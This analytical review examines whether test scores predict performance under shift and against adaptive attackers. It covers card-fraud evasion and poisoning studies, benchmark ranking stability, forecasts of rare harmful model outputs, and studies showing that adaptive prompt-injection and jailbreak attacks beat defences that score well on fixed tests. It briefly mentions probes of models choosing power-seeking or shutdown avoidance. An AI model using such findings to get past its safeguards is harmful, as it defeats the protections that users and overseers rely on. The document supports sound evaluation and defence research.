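Passive shift can make a bank miss more fraud even if fraudsters change nothing. In December, a genuine customer who buys presents from six unfamiliar shops may get a higher score than a thief who makes one ordinary purchase. Because investigators can check only 100 cards, each false alarm takes the place of another case. The 2020 lockdowns would have had a similar effect on a larger scale, when people who had rarely shopped online all began doing so at once. A model can adjust to such changes once genuine payments have labels, but the December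 labels may not arrive until after the holidays.

### Simulated fraudsters

Researchers studying deliberate evasion have mostly had to simulate the fraudster. In *Adversarial Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Zeager, Sridhar and colleagues applied the game-theoretic approach to real card data. According to the University of Virginia, where they did the work, they identified the strategy that would get the most frauds past a logistic regression classifier, assumed fraudsters would use it next, and retrained the classifier to expect it. The retrained classifiers did better than static ones, but the result depends on fraudsters choosing the strategy the researchers predicted.

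*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, simulated a fraudster who learned by trial and error. It drew on nearly 86 million card transactions from a large financial institution. The fraudster paid $50 for each stolen card, then chose between small purchases worth $5 and large ones worth $50 until the bank declined one. No card lasted beyond five purchases. The fraudster soon found the most profitable sequence of purchases when the bank kept its threshold fixed. He captured less of the available money when the bank changed the threshold at random after every 64 cards, and even less when it did so after every 32 or 16. More frequent changes brought no further benefit.

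The classifier was weak, with only three inputs and an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 (random guessing scores 0.5). The fraudster learned only from his own 200 cards, whereas real criminals can share what they find. Mead and colleagues measured how much he failed to steal, but not how many honest customers the changing thresholds would have inconvenienced.

Online banking gives an attacker more information, because malware on a customer's device can reveal past transfers as well as passwords. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, built a tool that disguised frauds as a customer's normal behaviour and showed on data from a large Italian bank that such attacks were feasible. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, then measured how much money attackers might steal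 this way.

They used about a million real transfers from one banking group, in two datasets covering 2012–2013 and 2014–2015. The data contained no known frauds, so experts helped them create artificial ones based on typical attacks. In the "black-box" test, the attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector but had the older dataset and one month of each victim's transfers. He trained his own detector on the older dataset, used it to test different times for each transfer, and submitted only the transfers it accepted. The table shows an attack in which he aimed to make five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts.

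| Bank's detector | Ordinary artificial frauds caught | Disguised frauds missed | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 62% | €8.1 million |
| XGBoost | 94% | 87% | €13.4 million |
| Active learning | 90% | 84% | €11.8 million |
| Neural network | 87% | 88% | €14.0 million |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98% | €16.2 million |
| Banksealer | 12% | 75% | €11.7 million |

Random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, had similar scores on ordinary frauds, but XGBoost lost over €5 million more to disguised ones. Banksealer, the system the bank actually used, caught few of the ordinary frauds, partly because it kept the bank's own settings, but it missed fewer disguised frauds than XGBoost.

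Knowing only the bank's training data or only its choice of features gave the attacker little further advantage. An attacker who knew everything was never caught. Against the random forest he stole slightly less, €7.7 million, because he submitted only the 32% of planned transfers that he knew would pass.

These figures probably overstate what a bank would lose. They include every transfer that got through, even when the bank had caught another from the same account and would normally have frozen it. The random forest detected at least one fraud on 68% of the accounts attacked. Banks also protect the transaction data that the attacker needs. Tests on other systems have had mixed results. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that attacks designed against one type of card-fraud model remain effective against others. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella and colleagues describe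 attacks that succeeded every time against their experimental model, but when they tried the same kinds of attack on a real production system, it accepted only 13.6% of the altered frauds.

### Poisoning through retraining, and the price of a defence

Counting undisputed payments as genuine also lets an attacker corrupt the training data. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated an attacker who starts with inconspicuous transfers. When the bank retrains its model, it labels the transfers it missed as genuine, and the attacker can then gradually steal more. Attackers with limited or no knowledge of the detector were caught in between 55% and 91% of cases, but some attacks lasted up to two months. The average sum stolen from 30 victims ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the set-up.

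As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered genuine transfers to resemble disguised frauds and added the ones the detector missed to the training data with the correct label. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped all the theft and otherwise usually reduced it by 32% to 96%. If the attacker knew about the defence, the reduction was usually 18% to 84%. The active-learning detector improved less and sometimes did worse than before. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, which matters a great deal when investigators can check only a few cases.

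Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, reports a smaller performance loss for a related method. The method, described in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, calculates how an attacker's changes to a raw payment would alter the model's features, and trains the model on the results. On real card data, it prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attack and reduced performance by less than 7% with no attack. These figures come from simulated attacks, so they don't show how real fraudsters would respond to the product.

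### Where counterfeiting went

Fraudsters can also abandon a type of payment altogether. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto a blank card, but a chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a working copy very hard to produce. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs widely between 2004 and 2006. The UK Cards Association, an industry body, published the losses on British cards:

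| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £130 million | £99 million | £170 million |
| Purchases without the card present | £151 million | £213 million | £328 million |
| All card fraud | £505 million | £427 million | £610 million |

Total fraud fell at first, but by 2008 it was higher than before the change. Fraud by phone, post and internet had more than doubled. Counterfeiting had also recovered, largely because criminals used copied British cards in countries where machines still read the magnetic stripe.

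A similar shift occurred in the United States after October 2015, when card networks began to hold merchants without chip readers liable for some counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimates that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. A bank that looked only at in-person fraud would have seen a 21% fall, although the total had risen by about 6%.

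Displacement explains only part of the increase, because online shopping was growing anyway and would have given fraudsters more opportunities even without chips. The move online also counts as passive shift for any one bank's classifier, since criminals were reacting to the chip and not to the classifier. For the payment system as a whole, it was an adaptive response to a defence.

### When the customer makes the payment

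In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money, for instance by posing as the bank or offering a fake investment. Chips and passwords give little protection because the real customer logs in from their usual device. The labels are also less reliable, because a customer who still believes the criminal may tell an investigator that the payment is genuine. The bank then trains its model on a wrong label that appears to be among its most reliable.

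UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, put losses from scams in which the victim makes the payment at £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier. Losses from unauthorized fraud, where someone else makes the payment, fell by 3% to £371.8 million. This is consistent with fraudsters moving from unauthorized fraud to scams, but half a year of data isn't enough to establish it. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most scam victims, which may encourage more people to report these scams.

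### Has AI sped up the fraudsters?

Some of the most widely quoted figures on AI and fraud are forecasts from companies that advise banks or sell them products, not counts of frauds in which criminals used AI. In 2024, for example, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027.

Official evidence supports a narrower claim. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network said that since 2023 financial institutions had reported more suspected deepfakes, often fake identity documents used to get past checks on new customers. The increase could partly reflect greater awareness. UK Finance breaks down losses by type of payment and scam, so its totals don't show how much AI contributed.

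None of these figures measures how quickly fraudsters adapt. To show that they are adapting faster, a bank would need to record how long each new defence kept working and find that this period had become shorter. AI can make convincing messages and fake voices cheaper to produce, which would increase scams even if criminals learned nothing about the bank's model.

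## What does a test score still mean after deployment?

The malware detector Drebin did well on a random test set but much worse on newer apps. The XGBoost fraud detector caught most ordinary frauds but missed most disguised ones. Both models' good scores were misleading, but for different reasons, and a larger test would not have fixed either problem. The two problems are easiest to compare in the most favourable case, when a model passes every test.

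### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and engineers test it on n independent inputs from the same distribution. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By statisticians' rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident after 10,000 tests without a failure that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That still allows up to 300 failures in a million ordinary uses. They would need three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

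This limit is helpful for ordinary use. If each failure costs $10, a million uses should cost no more than about $3,000. But an opponent chooses his inputs, and once he finds one that reliably makes the model fail, he can send it a million times. The damage then depends on how often he sends it and how soon somebody stops him, not on p.

The failure rate affects how long an attacker has to search. If the failure rate is p, an attacker who tries random inputs from the test distribution needs 1/p attempts on average to find a failure. When p is 0.03%, that is about 3,300 attempts, which cost about $33 at one cent each. So if a model passes 10,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that a random search would cost at least $33 on average. That is very little protection for a bank, and most attackers have better methods than random search.

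### New pictures and a familiar ranking

When nobody is reacting to the model, a score can become a less accurate forecast and still be useful for choosing between models. The classic evidence is an image recognition study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks that had been in use for about a decade. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand. The team took new images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then ran many published models on the old and new test sets.

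| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

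Every model did worse on the new pictures, but the ranking hardly changed. The new scores rose almost linearly with the old ones. On CIFAR-10, each extra percentage point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, so the better models lost less accuracy.

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder, and they found that a small detail of the labelling could cause this. The ImageNet workers picked out the pictures that matched a category. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when the researchers used only pictures that most workers had picked, but 12 points lower when they matched the original rate of agreement. All the pictures came from the same website and had correct labels.

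They also offer a simple mathematical model of how scores can fall while the ranking holds. Give each classifier a skill, s, and each picture a difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. For simplicity, this example assumes that all pictures are equally hard, so σ is zero. Two classifiers with skills of 2 and 1.5 then score 98% and 93% at a difficulty of 0, and 84% and 69% at a difficulty of 1. Both score lower on harder pictures, but the more skilled one stays ahead because both are tested on the same pictures.

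In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of shift. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when a line predicts every new score exactly. They trained 162 models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, using accuracy in the region of the world where it was lowest. R² was 0.98. For another replication of CIFAR-10, with 1,060 models, R² was above 0.99. These fits use a scale that stretches out differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%.

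An engineer facing such a shift could still choose models by their old scores. Predicting the new scores would take some labelled data from the new conditions, because nobody knows in advance the slope and position of the line relating old scores to new ones.

### Where the ranking changes without an opponent

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one, models for detecting tumours in tissue samples were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals, but their accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. In another, R² fell to 0.44 when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, but rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures.

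Later work found cases where the model that scored better on the old data scored worse on the new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found this in several real datasets and pointed out that researchers who select models by their old scores will never see it, because they discard the models that would have done best. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship between old and new scores.

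Shortcuts are another cause. A wildlife classifier may learn that a certain animal appears in daylight, which helps until a camera photographs the animal at night. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading test collections don't include shifts that would make such shortcuts fail. If so, the steady rankings of 2021 partly reflect which shifts researchers had chosen to study.

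The strongest evidence for this view comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Across all these images, the models' accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the old data. But they found 55,000 of the images on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

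Salaudeen and colleagues had searched for images that would reverse the correlation, so it is less surprising that they found some. However, they chose the images using one group of models and checked the result on another, and random selections of the same size kept the positive correlation. The share of images in the reversed subset also varied widely, down to 6% in a collection of drawings and photographs. In the preprint, they say that the familiar line "is often" a product of combining different cases, but in the conference version they say only that it "can be".

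A shift in the mix of cases can change which of two models scores higher, even if nobody attacks either one. Suppose model A gets 90% of common cases and 50% of unusual ones right, while model B gets 85% and 60%. A scores higher overall when a tenth of cases are unusual (86% to 82.5%), but B scores higher when half are (72.5% to 70%). An engineer can guard against this by reporting scores for each group separately, provided someone has identified the groups.

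Results for language models are mixed too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. Most models scored lower, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. In *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, natural rewordings typically changed a model's success rate on a question by 10 to 50 percentage points. They also reversed the ranking of some small models, in one case moving a 4-billion-parameter model above the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family, as one would expect from their sizes.

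*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports the newest and most discouraging result. Models typically moved six or seven places between rankings on tests of common sense and rankings on practical tasks. The tasks differed from the tests in more than their wording, though, so this is a harsher comparison than a new set of similar questions. As of 2026, an old ranking is a reasonable first guess when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, but a poor one when the task or the mix of cases changes much.

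### Why an opponent can reorder the models

Miller and colleagues also proved a theorem that shows how much the stable ranking depends on the absence of an opponent. They consider two classes of data, each spread around its own average, and a linear classifier with weights θ. The shift changes the distance between the averages, changes the spread, and pushes the averages in some direction Δ. On the stretched scale, the result is:

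new score = (constant × old score) + (another constant × overlap between Δ and θ)

The overlap ranges from −1 to 1. If the direction is random and the data have many features, the overlap will be close to zero for any given classifier. With 100,000 features, by the theorem, it is within 0.009 of zero at least 95% of the time. The second term then hardly matters, and every classifier's new score depends on its old one in the same way.

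An adversary who knows the classifier can choose the direction exactly opposite to its weights, which gives an overlap of −1. This moves the score more than 100 times as far as the limit for a random shift of the same size. Miller and colleagues point out that old and new scores may no longer lie near a line when an adversary picks the shift after seeing the models. Their condition that the direction be independent of the classifier is a version of the counterfactual test, because such a shift would have been the same for any model.

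The skill model fails for the same reason. It treats difficulty as a property of the input alone, but attackers can make inputs harder for one classifier than for another. Suppose they study the classifier with a skill of 2 and design inputs with a difficulty of 2.5 for it, but only 1 for the classifier with a skill of 1.5. The more skilled classifier now scores 31%, while the other still scores 69%.

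A fixed test set can't measure how well a model will withstand an opponent who adapts to it, because the data was collected before the opponent saw the model. Even a test set made entirely of attacks has this weakness if the attacks were aimed at older models. Of the two spam filters Lowd and Meek compared, the one that did better on ordinary email was easier to evade.

Publishing the scores may attract more attacks on the winner. If nine in ten companies buy the top-scoring spam filter and the rest buy the runner-up, a trick that defeats the winner reaches nine times as many customers. A spammer with time to study only one filter would therefore sensibly choose the winner. This argument is based on incentives and doesn't provide an estimate of the size of the effect.

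### Counting attempts, money and time

Against an opponent, it is more useful to measure how much work an attacker must do to make the model fail. A tester can count the attempts needed, estimate their cost, or record the time until the first successful attack. Lowd and Meek's counts of queries and added words were early measures of this kind.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a score can depend on the number of attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get past the safeguards. For each request, they first took a single answer in which the model always chose the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

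| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model ranks as safer can depend on the number of attempts. With few samples per request, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen. A buyer who expects persistent attackers might therefore choose a different model from one who expects casual misuse.

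The figures in the right-hand column may be too high. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that produced only harmless answers would appear to have produced a harmful one.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is also expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered version, and correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

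estimated risk = average of [h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)]

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. It requires access to the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model has and an outside attacker normally doesn't.

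Angell and colleagues also used this method to measure the effect of rewording. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. The risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. On average, an attacker would need about a million attempts if they kept repeating the original, but at most about 130 if they cycled through all 25 paraphrases, even if only the worst one ever worked. Anyone measuring an attacker's effort therefore has to specify what the attacker is allowed to try.

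Attempts become a cost once they have a price. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. An attacker who can then reuse it N times, for a gain of v each time, makes a profit if:

N × v > c / p

If each attempt costs a cent and one in a million succeeds, finding a failure costs an attacker about $10,000. The attacker would lose money by using it to steal one $50 purchase, but would profit by reusing it to steal 1,000. The same failure rate may therefore be safe enough for one business and too high for another. A developer can reduce the risk by banning accounts that probe the model or by fixing a failure before attackers have used it many times.

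The time attackers need to find a new failure matters for a similar reason. If they need an hour and engineers need a day to fix it, a working attack exists 96% of the time. If the search takes 30 days, a working attack exists about 3% of the time. Spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week, which gave Microsoft a rough measurement of the search time.

Measures of effort are harder to generalize than ordinary scores because hired testers are not a random sample of future attackers. The rule of three works for ordinary scores because the test cases are a random sample of future cases. If the testers fail for 40 hours, that shows only that these people, with these methods, needed more than 40 hours. Even if they succeed in two hours, someone else may do it in one. The known attack that takes the least effort sets an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, and that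 limit can drop suddenly when somebody publishes a better method.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers want to know about rare failures before release, when they have perhaps a thousand test queries and expect billions of real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from the test queries to the real ones. The method estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, rather than recording whether it did. This probability can be measurable even for a query that has not yet produced a harmful answer.

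Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast uses only those. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The researchers then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it:

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and a and b come from the fit. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

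Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the fitted line implies that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who saw no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 queries would therefore have good reason to expect some after deployment.

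Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

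Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated the harmful information. In cases where no query in the small sample had a probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted that the larger set would contain such a query 75% of the time.

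The method also worked for some behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave a model different instructions for its role, such as assistant to a sales team, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what it does when it can act freely.

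*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst performance can be forecast accurately from a few tasks. Training randomly splits tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment.

### When an opponent chooses the queries

All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this explicitly. They study what happens when the number of queries grows, and leave changes in the kind of query to later work. With that assumption, the chance that at least one of n queries will have a risk above some level τ is:

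1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less. If that share is 99.9%, 1,000 queries have about a 63% chance of including at least one with a risk above τ. Angell and colleagues used the same formula with their own estimates of risk. Using 30% of their paraphrased requests, they made a reliable forecast for the other 70%, but they had split the requests at random, so the two groups were alike by design.

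An attacker who learns from the model's replies changes F as he goes. If one wording almost works, his next hundred queries will resemble it, and they may all be riskier than anything in the developer's sample. Raising n in the formula doesn't account for this.

Jones and colleagues test an adversarial setting, but their adversary doesn't learn. Their main experiments model misuse by "non-adaptive adversaries", who draw every query from the same generator regardless of the answers. In a further experiment, a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model in order to test it) has a fixed budget and must choose between two models for writing the attacks. One writes better attacks but costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecast was right about the better choice in 63% of 223 set-ups, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two choices differed by more than a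 factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. The forecast is useful for planning a test, but the red-teamer commits to one generator and never adjusts the queries in response to a refusal.

The forecast is still useful against an adaptive attacker, because he can always ignore the replies and draw from the generator like everyone else. If the forecast is accurate, it therefore gives a minimum for what a determined attacker with n queries should be able to achieve. A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release. A low one is reassuring about ordinary users and unsophisticated attackers, but it sets no upper limit on what somebody could achieve by learning from each refusal.

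## Do tests of language-model safeguards predict resistance to attackers who adapt?

Several teams have compared how a language model's safeguards score on fixed tests with what attackers can achieve by learning from the model's replies. Safeguards have two main jobs. The first is to refuse harmful requests, and getting around the refusal is called a jailbreak. The second applies to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. An agent should ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or message it reads, and carry on with the user's task. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

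Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. For prompt injection, they also count how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent could score 0% on attack success by refusing to do anything.

### High scores for image defences that later failed

Misleading scores were already common in research on defending image classifiers against pictures that an attacker has slightly altered. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, and the re-test kept to each paper's threat model. Six of the defences failed completely and one failed partly. Used on their own, the six left the classifier with an accuracy of 9% or less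 under attack. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on attacked pictures, kept 47% accuracy, and the re-test did not contradict its designers' claims.

The seven defences had scored well because they disrupted the mathematical signal that standard test attacks follow to find a model's errors, but they left the errors in place. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed signs of a faulty test. For example, a test is faulty if an attacker who knows everything about a model does worse than one who knows little, or if an attacker who may change a picture without limit sometimes fails. In either case, the attack needs fixing before anyone can draw conclusions about the defence.

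Researchers have continued to publish defences that fail against attackers who adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite several studies, including one by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, that broke defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. They also re-tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past each of eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time.

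### The same defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their figures across defences because they followed each original paper's test procedure. He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) measured the gap more systematically in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven prompt-injection defences on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models acted as agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving office work, banking, travel and a messaging service. Each defence faced five static attacks, whose wording was fixed, and six adaptive ones, whose wording changed in response to the agent's behaviour. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best.

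| Defence | What it does | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | Surrounds outside text with reminders | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | Screens outside text with a classifier | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
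| PIGuard | Screens outside text with a classifier | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| DataSentinel | Runs a hidden check on the text | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| MELON | Runs a hidden check on the agent's actions | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| Average of the seven defences | | 21.7% | 41.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |

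The static scores were also an unreliable guide to choosing a defence. On Qwen, MetaSecAlign came first in both the static and adaptive tests. On Llama, PIGuard had the best static score of the seven defences but the worst adaptive score. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 35% of cases, the same rate as against the agent with no defence.

These comparisons are rough. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases per model, compared with 420 for the static attacks. Each case therefore moves an adaptive rate by 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also picked cases in which a simpler attack had already worked on the undefended agent, which would tend to raise the adaptive rates even if adapting achieved nothing.

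Results for undefended agents help check whether the choice of cases explains the gap. On average across all the attacks, not just the best one, static attacks succeeded against the undefended Qwen agent 33.3% of the time and adaptive attacks 32.1%. With a defence, the average rose from 12.9% for static attacks to 23.9% for adaptive ones. On Llama, the static and adaptive averages were 13.5% and 14.2% without a defence, and 6.2% and 12.6% with one. If the choice of cases were the main cause, the undefended agents should have shown a similar rise. Most of the difference in these averages therefore probably comes from defences that block familiar attacks better than new ones.

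### Why the gap varies

Adaptive attacks can add little when a defence already does badly against static ones. On Qwen, for example, static attacks succeeded about as often with Spotlighting as with no defence. The gap between static and adaptive results is largest for defences that looked nearly perfect against static attacks.

He et al. argue that existing defences mostly judge whether a piece of text resembles a known attack, when they should judge whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. PIGuard, for example, is a classifier trained on a fixed collection of attacks. A test made up of similar attacks measures how well PIGuard learned that collection.

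The results also depend on how capable the model is. With no attack and no defence, the Llama agent completed 48.5% of its ordinary tasks and the Qwen agent completed 61.9%. An agent that often fails at the user's task will probably often fail at the attacker's too, which keeps both success rates low and limits the gap between them. A more capable model with the same defence could therefore be easier to exploit.

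The attacker's resources can matter even more. For Spotlighting and Sandwiching, He and colleagues found gaps of 7 points or less between static and adaptive success rates. Nasr and colleagues tested the same two defences on AgentDojo and found static rates as low as 1% and adaptive rates above 95%. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, whereas the most successful attack in He and colleagues' later study had 200 tries per case. The set-ups must have differed in other ways too, since even the static rates were far apart. Because the gap varies so much between studies, no fixed correction can turn a static score into an adaptive one.

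### When the adaptive attack is weak

An adaptive test can also give false reassurance. In He and colleagues' study, one of the six adaptive methods produced the highest rate for every defence on both models. Without it, the average for Qwen would have been 32.5% instead of 41.8%. The highest adaptive rate for MetaSecAlign on Llama would have dropped from 20% to 2.5%, which is below its static rate.

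He and colleagues also propose a defence, which trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. No adaptive attack beat it in more than 7.5% of cases. None of the seven existing defences did as well, but the new defence's designers tested it themselves, on 40 cases per model. Many of the image defences looked equally promising until outsiders re-tested them.

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on another prompt-injection defence, tested the defence with a published attack that improves by learning from its successes. In most set-ups the attack received no reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper limits its claims to static attacks, rather than reporting a success rate of zero as evidence of robustness, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

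*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is similarly cautious about Progent, a defence that works outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. But the paper tested only one handwritten adaptive attack on one weak model, and warns that the low figure "may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense".

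Withstanding an attacker is stronger evidence for a defence when the same attacker has beaten other defences. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This counts in the filter's favour, although guarding a few secrets is a much narrower job than refusing every harmful request.

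### What fixed tests are good for

A bad static score is more informative than a good one. If attacks that anyone can look up succeed a third of the time, the defence has failed, and engineers don't need an expensive adaptive test to find out. Static tests are also good at catching regressions, or things an update has broken. If the success rate on the same 420 attacks rises from 3% to 10% after an update, the update is the likely cause, because the attacks have not changed.

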